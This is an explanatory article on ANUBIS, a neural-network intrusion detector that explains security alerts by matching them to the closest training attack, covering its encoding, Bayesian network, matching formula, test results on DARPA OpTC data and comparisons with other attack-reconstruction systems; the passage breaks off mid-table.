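# Explaining neural network security alerts by matching them to training examples

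## What is a case-based explanation of a security alert?

A case-based explanation of a security alert is a similar past example that the detection software shows the analyst beside the alert. Suppose that Microsoft Word starts cmd.exe, the Windows command shell. A program trained to recognise attacks flags the event, and the analyst asks why. The program can answer by showing a similar attack from its training examples. *ANUBIS* (Anjum, Iqbal and Hamelin, 2022) uses this alert to introduce a detector of long-running intrusions. The paper argues that earlier systems can report that Word started a command shell but cannot tell the analyst why this is suspicious. Its detector would explain that the event most resembles a training example of "macroless shellcode injection", in which a document runs an attacker's code without the macros that such attacks often rely on.

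The analyst has good reason to ask, because the event can also have an innocent cause. Haag (2021), who wrote a detection rule for this pair of programs at the security company Splunk, describes the behaviour as uncommon in normal use and common when someone opens a phishing attachment. Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction rules reference* lists an optional Windows rule that stops Office programs from starting other programs. But some legitimate business software also opens a command prompt from Office, as the security company Tenable warns in its guidance on that rule, *Block all Office applications from creating child processes*.

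### Classifiers, false positives and the alert queue

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. In security, the input is a record of activity on a computer or network, converted into a list of numbers, and the output is a label such as "malicious" or "benign", usually with a score. Developers train the classifier by adjusting it until its outputs agree with the known labels of a set of examples, and then run it on new activity. The activity it flags goes to a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems. According to *DEEPCASE*, by van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, junior operators and automated rules usually sort the incoming events and combine them into alerts, and senior operators investigate the high-priority ones.

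Many of these alerts turn out not to be attacks, for different reasons. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, use "false positive" only for harmless activity that a tool wrongly identifies as an attack. They call an alert a "benign trigger" if it correctly matches a security event for which the organisation has a legitimate explanation. For example, if a company's accounting software opens a command prompt from Word every Friday, a rule against Word starting cmd.exe will correctly fire each time, but the analyst won't need to act. Security practitioners interviewed for *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, attributed most of their supposed false positives to benign triggers.

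Attacks are so rare in the data that even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms. Anjum and colleagues say that attack activity typically makes up less than 0.001% of the events an organisation's computers log. A million events would then include fewer than ten from an attack, and a classifier that wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones would raise about 10,000 false alarms. Each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a long run of them leads to alert fatigue, in which analysts stop responding to alerts because there are too many to answer.

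Estimates of how many alerts a team receives differ widely. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for the vendor Prophet Security. The median organisation received roughly 100 alerts a day, but the largest organisations raised the mean to close to 1,000. A thorough investigation took about 75 minutes on average. Organisations left about 28% of their alerts uninvestigated, and 60% of respondents said that an alert they had neglected later proved to matter. Another 2026 survey, commissioned by the vendor Crogl and reported by CIO Dive, gives an average of 4,330 alerts a day, with only 37% investigated. Both vendors sell AI tools for this work, and both surveys rely on self-reported data.

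Yang and colleagues instead used logs to count the alerts that one monitoring tool raised between 2018 and 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where the security team has nine members. The tool raised 115 million alerts, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. About 0.01% were connected with a successful attack, at least 27% recorded failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers. Nine people could not read that many alerts, and from 2020 the centre handled some automatically, so these figures cover the tool's raw output, while the surveys probably cover something closer to an analyst's queue. The centre also runs an unusually open network. Still, with so few alerts connected with successful attacks, an analyst wants a quick way to tell whether an alert is worth investigating. In Kohgadai's survey, 41% of respondents named a lack of explainability as a barrier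 to using AI in security operations, second only to data privacy.

### From system events to activations

One reason for false alarms is that a single event carries little information. Van Ede and colleagues describe a phishing attack that triggers four detectors in turn. They detect a link to a recently registered website, a download with a self-signed certificate, a compressed executable, and a program that contacts a server at regular intervals. Any one of these could be harmless. A new company has a recently registered website, and ordinary software regularly contacts a server to check for updates. It is much harder to find a harmless explanation for all four on the same machine.

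A provenance graph is a way of keeping such connections. It records which process started, read, wrote or contacted what, and it links each event to the event that caused it, even if days passed between them. Here is a very small one:

```
winword.exe
├── opens   report.docx
├── starts  chrome.exe
│           └── writes  download.txt
└── starts  cmd.exe
            └── writes  update.exe
```

An event trace is a chain of events in the graph, each the parent of the next. Anjum and colleagues produce one by picking a process in the graph and walking downwards from it for a fixed number of steps. The drawing contains their example of harmless activity, winword.exe → chrome.exe → download.txt, in which someone follows a link in a document and saves a file. It also contains winword.exe → cmd.exe → update.exe, an invented trace that should worry an analyst more. The order of the programs matters.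 When a command shell starts Word, somebody has probably opened a document from the command line, which Anjum and colleagues treat as benign. The suspicious event is Word starting a command shell.

To classify a trace, the software first turns it into numbers that represent features such as the type of each event and the time since its parent event. A neural network then passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights set during training, adds the products in various combinations, and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it outputs for a given input. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the final layer turns the last hidden activation into a prediction.

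Take a hidden layer that outputs only three numbers (real ones output dozens or hundreds), and suppose it gives these invented values:

| Input | Activation | Distance from the alert |
|---|---|---|
| The alert: Word starts cmd.exe | 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 | 0 |
| Training example: Excel starts PowerShell, an attack | 0.8, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.14 |
| Training example: Word starts Chrome, harmless | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 1.17 |

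The distance is the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. The alert shares a program with the harmless example and none with the attack. After training, though, the network may be little affected by which Office program is involved and strongly affected by whether it starts a command interpreter, in which case the alert's activation lies close to the attack's. In an ordinary network, everything after a layer depends only on that layer's activation, so two inputs with identical activations receive identical predictions, and two with similar activations usually receive similar ones.

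### Scoring the parts or showing a case

The most familiar way to explain a network's prediction is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed. One simple method sets part of the input to zero and measures how much the prediction changes. LIME, a widely used technique, makes many small changes to the input, records the network's prediction for each, and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the scores. For the Word alert, an attribution might give a high score to the parent process's name and a low one to the time of day. The analyst then knows where to look, but still has to work out why that parent process would be a bad sign.

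A case-based explanation shows the whole input beside a similar past example. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, describe the strategy as presenting similar past examples to support and justify a recommendation. The matched example gives the analyst an incident that someone has already labelled, perhaps with a name and a known course of events. But it doesn't show which of its many details caused the match. Cunningham and Nugent also note that users may not see why a case is relevant, and that simply supplying the nearest one has shortcomings.

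The approach comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program solves a new problem by finding the most similar problems it has stored and reusing or adapting their solutions. For example, a case-based program that values a house finds similar houses and works from their prices. It can explain its estimate by showing the user the houses it used. Someone has to decide how much each feature counts toward similarity, such as whether an extra bedroom matters more than a better street, and retrieval will be poor if those weights are wrong.

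Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed in 1999 that a trained neural network could supply this measure of similarity, as Keane and Kenny (2019) recount in their survey, *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*. Caruana's group had a network that predicted whether patients with pneumonia would die, but doctors could not see how it reached its predictions. Their method records the activation of the network's hidden layer for a new patient and for every patient in the training data. It then shows the doctor the training patient whose activation is closest to the new patient's by straight-line distance. Nobody has to decide by hand how much weight to give age relative to blood pressure, because training has already shaped the hidden layer around the differences that help to predict death. Anjum and colleagues apply the same idea to attacks, with event traces in place of patients.

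In the same year, a group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology also paired networks with stored cases. It extracted a weight for each input feature from the network and used these weights to compare the inputs themselves, so a person could see which features mattered. Keane and Kenny suggest that this readability may be why few researchers followed Caruana in using the hidden layer, whose numbers have no obvious meaning to a human reader. They also point out that Caruana's 1999 paper, which introduced the idea, gave no detailed results on how well the method worked and reported no trial with users.

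### Explaining how, and explaining why the answer is good

An analyst who asks why an alert was raised may be asking about the software or about the attack. Keane and Kenny take from earlier work on case-based reasoning a distinction between transparency, which explains how a system reached its answer, and justification, which explains why the answer is a good one. In the house-price program, a retrieved case provides both. A neural network classifies a trace by multiplying and adding, without looking up old cases. A separate step finds a similar example, which can justify the network's answer but doesn't show how the network reached it. Keane and Kenny therefore classify the method as post-hoc, or after-the-fact, explanation.

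In their example from image recognition, a network classifies an image of the digit 6 as a 0, and the nearest training examples look like 6s but are labelled 0. These examples are a good clue to how the mistake came about, but they don't support the answer. The same could happen in security if someone had labelled a few harmless maintenance scripts as attacks in the training data. A match with one of those scripts would help the engineer who maintains the detector, but it would mislead an analyst who took it as proof of an intrusion.

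An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model actually reached its prediction. It is plausible to the degree that it convinces a person, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the software picked the matched example without using the network, by searching its files for "winword.exe" and "cmd.exe". It might well return a textbook phishing attack, which the analyst would find persuasive but which would reveal nothing about the network. That example could still help justify the alert if the two incidents have a lot in common. Conversely, the example with the closest activation might be an obscure trace whose connection with the alert nobody can see.

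A case that reflects the model more closely is more convincing only if the reader recognises and accepts the model's grounds, and a network can reach a correct answer on grounds that no analyst would accept. Researchers have sometimes treated closeness to the model and persuasiveness as one quality. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), who used locally important features to help select cases, wrote that theirs were "a better reflection of the black-box solution and thus more convincing explanations". Matching by activations, unlike a keyword search, does at least use numbers from which the network computes its prediction. But researchers have to test on people whether the resulting cases are helpful, and for a long time they rarely did. In the papers they surveyed, Keane and Kenny found fewer than five with adequate user testing of the claim that cases make a model easier to interpret.

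## How does ANUBIS find the training attack closest to an alert?

ANUBIS passes a flagged event trace through its network, compares the activations with those of every attack trace in its training data, and returns the attack whose activations differ least. It searches only if it has classified the flagged trace several times with similar results. Which traces count as close depends on how the software converts the log of system events into numbers.

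### From the log to a trace

ANUBIS first arranges the events in a computer's log into a provenance graph, with each process above the events it caused. Anjum and colleagues pruned their graphs heavily, removing, for example, network pings and the routine messages two computers exchange to open a connection.

Identifiers in the log determine which process each event is placed under. FKIE-CAD's *OpTC*, a catalogue entry for the data on which Anjum and colleagues tested ANUBIS, reproduces some of the raw records. In one, svchost.exe, a program that runs Windows services, starts a network flow on the morning of 23 September 2019. The record holds one long code for the process and another for the flow, and software can build the graph by matching such codes across records. A wrong code attaches an event to the wrong parent. *A New Hope for DARPA OpTC* (Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud, 2025) found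 errors of this kind in 40% of the processes, affecting only about 4% of the events.

Anjum and colleagues tried traces of two, four and six events. A trace of two contains only an event and its parent. In the Word example, it would include Word starting cmd.exe but not cmd.exe then writing the file update.exe. On the first day of the test data, going from two events to four raised precision (the share of flagged traces that are attacks) from 93% to almost 100%, and recall (the share of attacks that the detector flags) from 96% to 100%. Precision with six events was slightly lower than with four on that day and slightly higher on the other two. Longer traces also need more memory, because the running system has to keep more ancestors of each new event. The first day's graph took up 99 megabytes with traces of two events and 573 megabytes with traces of six.

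The paper also lists average trace lengths of 8 to 16 events but doesn't explain how these became traces of two, four or six events. Presumably the software cut the longer traces into pieces.

### Encoding each event and its neighbourhood

ANUBIS describes every event in a trace with two rows of numbers. One row covers the event itself: its type, the time since its parent event, the name and location of the parent process, and whether a system or user process triggered it. It leaves out process IDs, which change every time a program runs and would only add noise.

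The other row covers the event's neighbourhood, meaning the earlier events with the same parent. When Word starts cmd.exe, the neighbourhood is everything Word has already done, such as opening report.docx and starting Chrome. ANUBIS sorts these events into four types: processes, files, network flows and shell commands. It assumes that each type follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that arrive independently at a steady average rate, λ. From this it computes two numbers for each type, so the row holds eight.

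Four of the eight are the expected number of events minus the actual number. If Word would normally have started one process by this point and has started six, the entry for processes is −5. The remaining four concern timing. For the type of event that has just occurred, ANUBIS computes the probability of waiting no longer than the actual gap, Δt, since the last event of that type:

```
P(wait ≤ Δt) = 1 − e^(−λΔt)
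```

If Word connects to the network once every two minutes on average, λ is 0.5 per minute. When a new connection comes ten seconds after the last, λΔt is 0.5 × 1/6, or about 0.083, and the formula gives 0.08. After a gap of twelve minutes, it gives 0.998. Anjum and colleagues interpret a value close to 0 as an event that came too early and a value close to 1 as one that came too late. A single early connection is weak evidence, since 8% of gaps would be that short by chance at this rate, but the neural network receives this value together with all the others.

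For the other three types, the next event hasn't happened yet, so ANUBIS computes the probability of waiting longer than the time that has already passed, which is e^(−λΔt). If Word normally touches three files a minute and has touched none for a minute, the probability is e^(−3), or about 0.05, which means a file event is overdue.

Real programs don't keep to a steady rate. Word, for example, may open dozens of files as it starts and then none for ten minutes. The paper justifies the Poisson distribution on the grounds that new events are rare in any one neighbourhood, and it doesn't say how ANUBIS estimates λ for a process with little history. Still, inaccurate probabilities can help a network separate attacks from normal activity, and these seem to have helped a lot. On traces of four events from the first day, precision rose from 75% and recall from 78% to almost 100% when the neighbourhood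 row covered all four types instead of only processes. Encoding 100 traces then took 0.97 seconds, up from 0.39.

The neighbourhood row also affects which training attack is closest. Two traces can list the same programs in the same order yet have quite different encodings, because of what else the parent processes had done and how quickly. An analyst who compares only the program names cannot see this difference.

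### A network whose weights vary

The classifier begins with two LSTM (long short-term memory) layers side by side. Each reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a summary of earlier items, so its output depends on the order of the events. One layer presumably reads the rows about the events and the other reads the rows about their neighbourhoods, though the paper says only that both sets of rows go into the classifier.

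After the LSTM layers comes a Bayesian neural network. An ordinary network has a fixed value for each weight once training is over. A Bayesian network instead has a range of plausible values for each weight, and the software draws a fresh value from that range whenever it makes a prediction. ANUBIS uses the version from Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*. In this version training finds a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every weight, and the software draws the weight w from a bell curve with that mean and deviation:

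```
w = μ + σ × ε
```

Here ε is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a weight has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, then an ε of 1.2 gives a weight of 0.52, and an ε of −0.7 gives 0.33. Storing two numbers for each weight doubles the size of the model, but training then produces what Blundell and colleagues describe as an infinite ensemble of networks instead of a single one.

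Training has to settle how far each weight may vary. It does so by minimising a loss with two parts, usually known as the ELBO loss:

```
loss = KL[ q(w) ‖ P(w) ] − E[ log P(data | w) ]
```

P(w) is the prior, a distribution of weights that the developers choose in advance, and q(w) is the distribution that the network learns. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q(w) departs from the prior. The other part averages, over draws of the weights, how probable the network makes the correct labels. If many predictions depend on a weight, it can't vary much without making some of them worse, so training narrows its range. If a weight has little effect on predictions for the training examples, its range can stay close to the prior.

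A trace that resembles the training examples should therefore receive similar predictions from one draw to the next, and an unfamiliar trace should receive scattered ones. Anjum and colleagues give the example of a network trained to recognize handwritten digits. Given a picture of a car, the network must still output a digit, but if it is Bayesian, its output should vary across draws. ANUBIS measures this variation with an uncertainty score, which is the standard deviation of repeated predictions on the same trace.

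However, a low score does not guarantee that the training data contained anything similar. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes a digit-reading network that classified some pictures of clothing with high certainty. That network's predictions were varied by switching off random parts of it, which is not the technique ANUBIS uses, but ANUBIS could have the same problem with an attack unlike any in its training data. Its network might classify the attack consistently, and ANUBIS would then retrieve a training attack that has little in common with it.

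### Which alerts receive a matched example

ANUBIS treats a trace as an attack if the predicted probability is above 0.5. It looks for a matched example only if the standard deviation is also no more than 0.1. The paper illustrates the rule with ten predictions on each of two traces:

| | Consistent predictions | Scattered predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the ten | 0.794 | 0.186 |
| Highest of the ten | 0.92 | 0.986 |
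| Mean | 0.873 | 0.589 |
| Standard deviation | 0.042 | 0.215 |
| What the analyst receives | An alert with a matched example | An alert without one |

Two of the ten scattered predictions fall below 0.5, so a detector that drew its weights only once would have about a one-in-five chance of classifying that trace as harmless. Averaging the predictions makes the alert more stable, and the analyst can see from the deviation how much the draws differed.

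The rule tests how consistent the scores are across draws, not how high they are. A trace that scored 0.55 on every draw would qualify for a matched example, while one whose scores ranged from 0.6 to 1 could fail, even though every score indicated an attack.

Anjum and colleagues chose the limit of 0.1 by trial and error. They first tried 0.05, but the results "were not great". They don't say whether too few alerts qualified or something else went wrong, and they don't compare the examples matched under the two limits.

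Anjum and colleagues explain only the consistent predictions because, they argue, analysts have time to investigate few alerts and should begin with those the detector is most certain about. When the network's answers vary, the analyst therefore gets no past case to help assess the alert, although it may be harder to judge. The researchers leave explanations of uncertain predictions to future work, but suggest that analysts could review uncertain traces and add some of them to the training data, so that the network becomes more certain about similar ones later.

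### The matching formula

Once a trace qualifies, ANUBIS records the activation of each layer and does the same for an attack trace from the training set. It then computes the straight-line distance between the two activations at every layer and averages the distances. For a flagged trace T, a training trace S and a network with k layers, the formula is:

```
d(T, S) = (1/k) × ( ‖L1(T) − L1(S)‖ + ... + ‖Lk(T) − Lk(S)‖ )
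```

L1(T) is the first layer's activation when T is the input, and the double bars mean straight-line distance. ANUBIS calculates this distance for every attack trace in the training set and returns the closest one. It doesn't search the harmless traces, so it matches even a false alarm that qualifies to an attack, no matter how close the nearest harmless trace is.

Caruana's method for the pneumonia network compared patients at a single hidden layer. Averaging over several layers can give a different answer, as an invented case with two layers shows. The first layer outputs two numbers and the second outputs one, which could be the predicted probability of an attack:

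| | First layer | Second layer | Distance at first layer | Distance at second layer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged trace | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8 | | | |
| Training attack A | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Training attack B | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 |

ANUBIS would return A, although B receives exactly the same prediction as the flagged trace and a search at the second layer alone would have returned B. The average favours A because B's first-layer activations are rather different from those of the flagged trace. This may well be what an analyst wants, since two attacks can be equally obvious and have nothing else in common. But the paper doesn't compare the average with a single-layer search, so it gives no evidence on which finds better examples.

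### Choices that the formula leaves open

The layers of a network usually differ in size, and a larger layer tends to produce larger distances. Two activations that differ by 0.1 in each of four numbers are 0.2 apart, while two that differ by 0.1 in each of a hundred numbers are 1 apart. A plain average of the layers' distances would therefore depend mostly on the larger layer. The paper doesn't specify whether ANUBIS rescales the distances to correct for this, or how many numbers each layer outputs.

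The range of the values matters in the same way. Suppose the second layer in the toy case output numbers three times as large for the same attacks: 2.4 for the flagged trace, 2.1 for A and 2.4 for B. The average distance to A would rise to 0.25, the distance to B would stay at 0.20, and ANUBIS would return B.

It is also unclear which layers are included in the average. The paper refers to the layers of the Bayesian network, so the average probably leaves out the two LSTM layers, even though they are the ones that read the sequence of events.

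Another gap concerns the weights. In a Bayesian network, every draw of the weights gives a trace a new activation at a layer. If the weight with a mean of 0.4 multiplies an input of 1, one draw might give 0.52 and another 0.33, so the same trace would lie at a distance of 0.19 from itself. If the flagged trace and the training attacks passed through the network with different draws, some of the distance between them would come from chance, and the closest attack could change from one search to the next.

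The developers could avoid this by setting every weight to its mean, using one draw for all the traces, or averaging the activations over many draws. The paper doesn't say which of these they did, if any. Valdenegro-Toro explains that in the standard software for this kind of network, all the inputs in one batch share a draw and the next batch gets a new one. A program that processed the training attacks in several batches could therefore compare activations from different draws without the developers intending it.

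Fixed weights would also be faster, because ANUBIS could compute the activations of the training attacks once and store them. If it drew new weights for each alert, it would have to pass all the training attacks through the network again, about 18,000 traces on the first day of the test data.

### The OpTC data

Anjum and colleagues tested ANUBIS on data released by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The data come from a trial of whether the agency's monitoring technology would still detect attacks when it covered a thousand computers. According to DARPA's *Operationally Transparent Cyber (OpTC)*, the release page for the data, the computers were virtual Windows machines running scripts that imitated office work by writing documents and presentations, exchanging emails and visiting websites. On three days in September 2019, a team of hired attackers broke into randomly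 chosen machines and used them to attack others. The number of machines varied between 500 and 1,000 during this time, and the release covers only 500 of them, according to the catalogue entry by FKIE-CAD.

Anjum, Iqbal and Hamelin, who built ANUBIS, had already described these data in *Analyzing the Usefulness of the DARPA OpTC Dataset in Cyber Threat Detection* (2021). They counted 17,433,324,390 events, of which 292,367 (about 17 in every million) belonged to attacks. Network flows made up 72% of all events, file events 12% and process events 9%.

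Each of the three days has a different attack. On the first, the attackers used PowerShell Empire, a toolkit for controlling compromised Windows machines, to gain a foothold, obtain higher privileges and move between machines. The second day's attack included data theft, and the third day's used a malicious program disguised as a software update. Shell events are rare in the normal activity but make up a noticeable share of the attack events, because the attackers typed so many commands. This probably makes the attacks easier to detect than those of an intruder who works quietly on a network where administrators also use the shell.

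### Detection results

Anjum and colleagues built a separate graph for each day and drew five million harmless traces from each. They used 80% of the traces for training and 20% for testing. Because attack traces were rare, they repeated them in the training data so that the network would see more of them. The paper reports these results:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless traces | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
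| Attack traces | 22,919 | 26,212 | 8,343 |
| Precision | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| False positives | 147 | 235 | 12 |
| False positive rate | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.000 |

On these figures, ANUBIS misses almost no attacks and raises very few false alarms. The figures are for the best trace length on each day, which the researchers appear to have chosen by looking at the test results. That probably makes the detector look only a little better than it is, since traces of four and six events performed almost equally well.

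How the researchers divided the traces into training and test sets could matter more. The paper doesn't say whether they kept later activity out of the training set. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) points out that a random division lets a detector learn from events that happen after the ones it has to judge. If the researchers divided the traces randomly, an attack trace in the test set could also share events with one in the training set, because the software draws both by walking through the same graph. ANUBIS would then easily find a close match, and we would learn little from the result about how it handles an intrusion by a different attacker.

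The false positive rate is hard to establish because the paper gives four different figures: less than 2% in the introduction, an average of 0.003 (0.3%) in the results table, 2.28% in the discussion of that table, and 2.8% in the conclusion. None of them fits the number of false positives, which averages 131 a day. A fifth of five million harmless traces is one million, and 131 would be about 0.01% of that.

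The precision figures help narrow this down. The test set for the first day should contain about 4,600 attack traces. A false positive rate of 2.8% would add 28,000 false alarms, which would make precision about 14%. Even a rate of 0.3% would give a precision of only about 60%. The 147 false positives in the table would give 97%, fairly close to the reported 99%. So either the number of false positives is roughly right and all four rates are wrong, or the researchers tested ANUBIS on far fewer harmless traces than the paper implies.

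Even if the lowest figure is correct, precision would probably be lower in practice. Attacks make up about 0.5% of the first day's traces but only 17 in every million recorded events. If attack traces were as rare as attack events, a million traces would contain about 17 attacks, and the same error rate would produce 147 false alarms. Only about one alert in ten would be real. This is a rough estimate because traces and events are different units.

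Precision figures for similar detectors also need careful reading. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) examined a system called ThreaTrace, which had 94% precision under a scoring method that gives credit for alarms close to an attack in the graph. Only 7 of its 994 alarms were on items labelled as part of an attack. The paper did not examine ANUBIS.

### How many predictions qualified

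Anjum and colleagues also counted how many of the malicious predictions in the test set had a low enough uncertainty score to receive a matched example:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious predictions | 6,876 | 7,863 | 2,503 | 17,242 |
| Qualified for a matched example | 6,523 | 7,805 | 2,466 | 16,794 |
| Share | 94.9% | 99.3% | 98.5% | 97.4% |

About 97% qualified, so the limit of 0.1 excluded very little. The one match the paper shows passed easily, with a probability of 0.91 and a deviation of 0.024.

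These counts don't agree with the rest of the paper either. On each day the number of malicious predictions is almost exactly 30% of that day's attack traces, although only 20% of the traces should have been in the test set. The researchers may have used a different split here. The consistent 30% also suggests that they counted the attacks in the test set rather than everything ANUBIS flagged. If so, the 97% excludes false alarms, and the paper doesn't say how many of those would have reached an analyst with a matched attack. The same table lists 137 predictions as "incorrect" without defining the word, and the daily figures (31, 94 and 12) match the number of false positives only on the third day.

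The 97% also doesn't measure the quality of the matches. A prediction qualifies because the network's answers agree, which is determined before ANUBIS searches for a training attack. The paper doesn't report how often a security analyst, or anyone else, judged the retrieved attack similar to the one in the alert.

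## How does a matched example become an attack story?

ANUBIS retrieves the training attack closest to the alert, but a person has to turn the match into a story by comparing the two event traces and stating what they have in common. Anjum and colleagues did this for the one match they display, and they say the network had learned the pattern they found. Other systems build attack stories without a matched example, and some of their methods could make the comparison more systematic.

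### What happened, and why it counts as an attack

Anjum and colleagues divide attack story reconstruction into two questions. The first is which events belong to the attack and in what order. The second is why those events are an attack. They believe ANUBIS is the first system to answer the second, although its answer may justify an alert without showing how the network produced it.

### Tracing causes and naming techniques

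The oldest way to assemble an attack story is to follow causes backwards. *Backtracking Intrusions*, by King and Chen, presents BackTracker, a program that starts from a single suspicious item, such as a file, finds the files and processes that could have affected it, and draws the chains of events that connect them. Suppose the item is update.exe. The command shell wrote it, Word started the shell, and Word had already opened report.docx, so the drawing includes all of these. It omits Chrome and download.txt because they could not have affected update.exe. The analyst can now see that the intrusion probably began with a document. King and Chen tested BackTracker on honeypots, computers set up for attackers to break into, and it highlighted the attackers' point of entry each time.

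However, the drawing can include things that could have affected a file but didn't. If Word had opened fifty documents before it started the shell, all fifty would appear, even if only one carried the attack. The drawing also doesn't label which steps are typical of an attack and which are ordinary.

*HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) adds such labels automatically. The labels come from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques kept by the nonprofit MITRE, which at the time described close to 200. HOLMES has rules that recognise some of these techniques in a provenance graph. One rule matches any process that reads data from a network address outside a trusted list, and its severity is low because browsers do this routinely. Another matches the start of a command-line program, but only if the program is closely enough connected to a process that already shows signs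 of compromise. HOLMES then links the matched steps wherever information could have flowed from one to the next.

Milajerdi and colleagues illustrate this with an attack on a web server. The attacker sends the server malicious data, takes over its process and connects it to a machine that issues commands. After gaining administrator rights, the attacker looks up the user and computer names, copies password hashes into a temporary file, sends the file out and deletes it. HOLMES reduces the many log entries from this attack to a short graph of named steps. In one five-day set of logs, it picked out 86 suspicious steps from about 3 million events.

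HOLMES can also show an analyst why an event is suspicious by displaying the rule that the event matched. Because HOLMES detects attacks with these rules, the matched rule both justifies the alert and shows how HOLMES reached it. So Anjum and colleagues go too far when they suggest that earlier systems could only produce attack stories. Their better objection is that experts have to write the rules, and that attackers can evade them with new exploits. HOLMES can't produce a story for an attack that its rules don't cover.

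*POIROT* (2019) starts with a known attack story and looks for matching events in the logs. Suppose a security company publishes a report about an attack in which a document makes Word start a shell, which then saves a program. An analyst draws this as a small graph, and POIROT searches the provenance graph for a part that fits it. The result pairs each item in the report with an item in the organisation's own logs. The search takes a few minutes even in graphs with millions of nodes. This result is close to a matched example, except that the known attack comes from a written report and the correspondence is explicit. Anjum and colleagues note that drawing the graph takes considerable expertise.

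The system most similar to ANUBIS is *ATLAS* (Alsaheel, Nan and colleagues, 2021), which also uses a neural network that reads sequences of events. When the network flags a sequence, ATLAS maps it back to the events it came from, and these form the attack story. On average, 91% of the attack steps ATLAS reported were correct, and it found 97% of all the attack steps. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2023) report in *AIRTAG* that their system had 16.5% more true positives than ATLAS. Since 16.5% more than 97% would exceed 100%, ATLAS must have done worse in their comparison, or they must have counted differently.

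ATLAS has to start from something already known to be part of the attack. Aly, Mansour and Youssef (2025) warn in *OCR-APT* that a wrong starting point can spoil the whole reconstruction. Even a correct attack story doesn't explain why the network gave the sequence a high score, which Anjum and colleagues want to explain with a matched example. They say that ANUBIS can reconstruct attacks as ATLAS does, because its event traces are similar to ATLAS's sequences, but they don't test this. The traces they tried have at most six events, while the attackers in their data were active for a whole day and moved between machines. Reconstructing that day would require joining thousands of flagged traces, each with its own matched example, and the paper describes no way to do so.

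### The match that ANUBIS displays

Anjum and colleagues show one flagged trace (probability 0.91, deviation 0.024) beside its matched example. This is how they describe the two traces:

| | Flagged trace | Matched example |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Code enters cmd.exe | One PowerShell process puts code into another |
| Browser | Firefox | Internet Explorer |
| Destination | A malicious website | A malicious website |

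The researchers admit that "at a first glance, two event traces do not offer any resemblance." The traces involve different programs, so an analyst who compared only the program names would probably dismiss the match. But after "detailed analysis", the researchers conclude that both traces follow one pattern, in which a command interpreter receives injected code and a browser then visits a malicious site. They write that ANUBIS "understands" this common structure.

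The researchers found the pattern by reading the traces. They don't describe a procedure for finding it, how long the analysis took, or whether anyone else independently reached the same conclusion. They say the analyst receives a report with an attack story based on the matched example, but they describe no software that writes it. An analyst would presumably have to repeat the detailed analysis for every alert.

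Even Anjum and colleagues seem to have misread part of the matched example. The injected code contains text that identifies a browser to websites and begins with "Mozilla". They infer that the code opened Internet Explorer because Mozilla Firefox wasn't installed. But nearly every browser's identification begins with "Mozilla" for historical reasons, and the rest of this one belongs to Internet Explorer 11. Attackers often include such text to make their traffic look like ordinary browsing. The Windows function that the code uses can also download a file without opening a browser. Internet Explorer may therefore have started for another reason, which would make an important step in the shared pattern doubtful.

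### Other explanations for the match

Even if the researchers described both traces correctly, the network may not have matched them because of the shared pattern. The inputs that Anjum and colleagues list don't include the content of injected code or whether a website is malicious, although the list is incomplete. From the listed inputs alone, the network could at most have recognised something like a command interpreter followed by a network connection.

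The two activations could also be similar for reasons that have little to do with the pattern:

- Timing may account for the match, because much of the network's input concerns it. Two scripts that run their commands within a fraction of a second could look alike whatever the commands do.
- The processes may have had similar event counts. A process that has only just started has done very little, so two new command interpreters would have similar neighbourhoods.
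- Both traces may come from the same machine and the same hour, since the paper doesn't say that the researchers kept related traces out of the test set. They could then have a lot in common that wouldn't recur in another intrusion.
- The pattern may simply be common. ANUBIS searches only the training attacks, and the hired attackers relied heavily on PowerShell. If half of the training attacks contained a command interpreter followed by a network connection, a random choice would fit the description half of the time.

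Anjum and colleagues don't report how many training attacks fit the pattern, though counting them would be easy and would show how common it is. Their discussion of the match also doesn't give the distance between the two traces, so the closest attack may not have been very close. And this is one match, picked by the researchers, out of 16,794 predictions that qualified for one.

The example suggests that the network can match attacks that use different programs. That would be useful, since an attacker can easily replace PowerShell with cmd.exe. To find out what the match depended on, the researchers would have to experiment on the network, for example by changing a trace's timing but not its programs.

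### Making the shared pattern explicit

Software could find the shared pattern by naming the technique behind each event, as HOLMES does. Take the alert in which Word starts a shell, and suppose that its matched example is a similar attack through Excel. With technique names from ATT&CK, the comparison might look like this:

| Flagged trace | Matched example | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| A user opens report.docx in Word | A user opens a spreadsheet in Excel | User execution |
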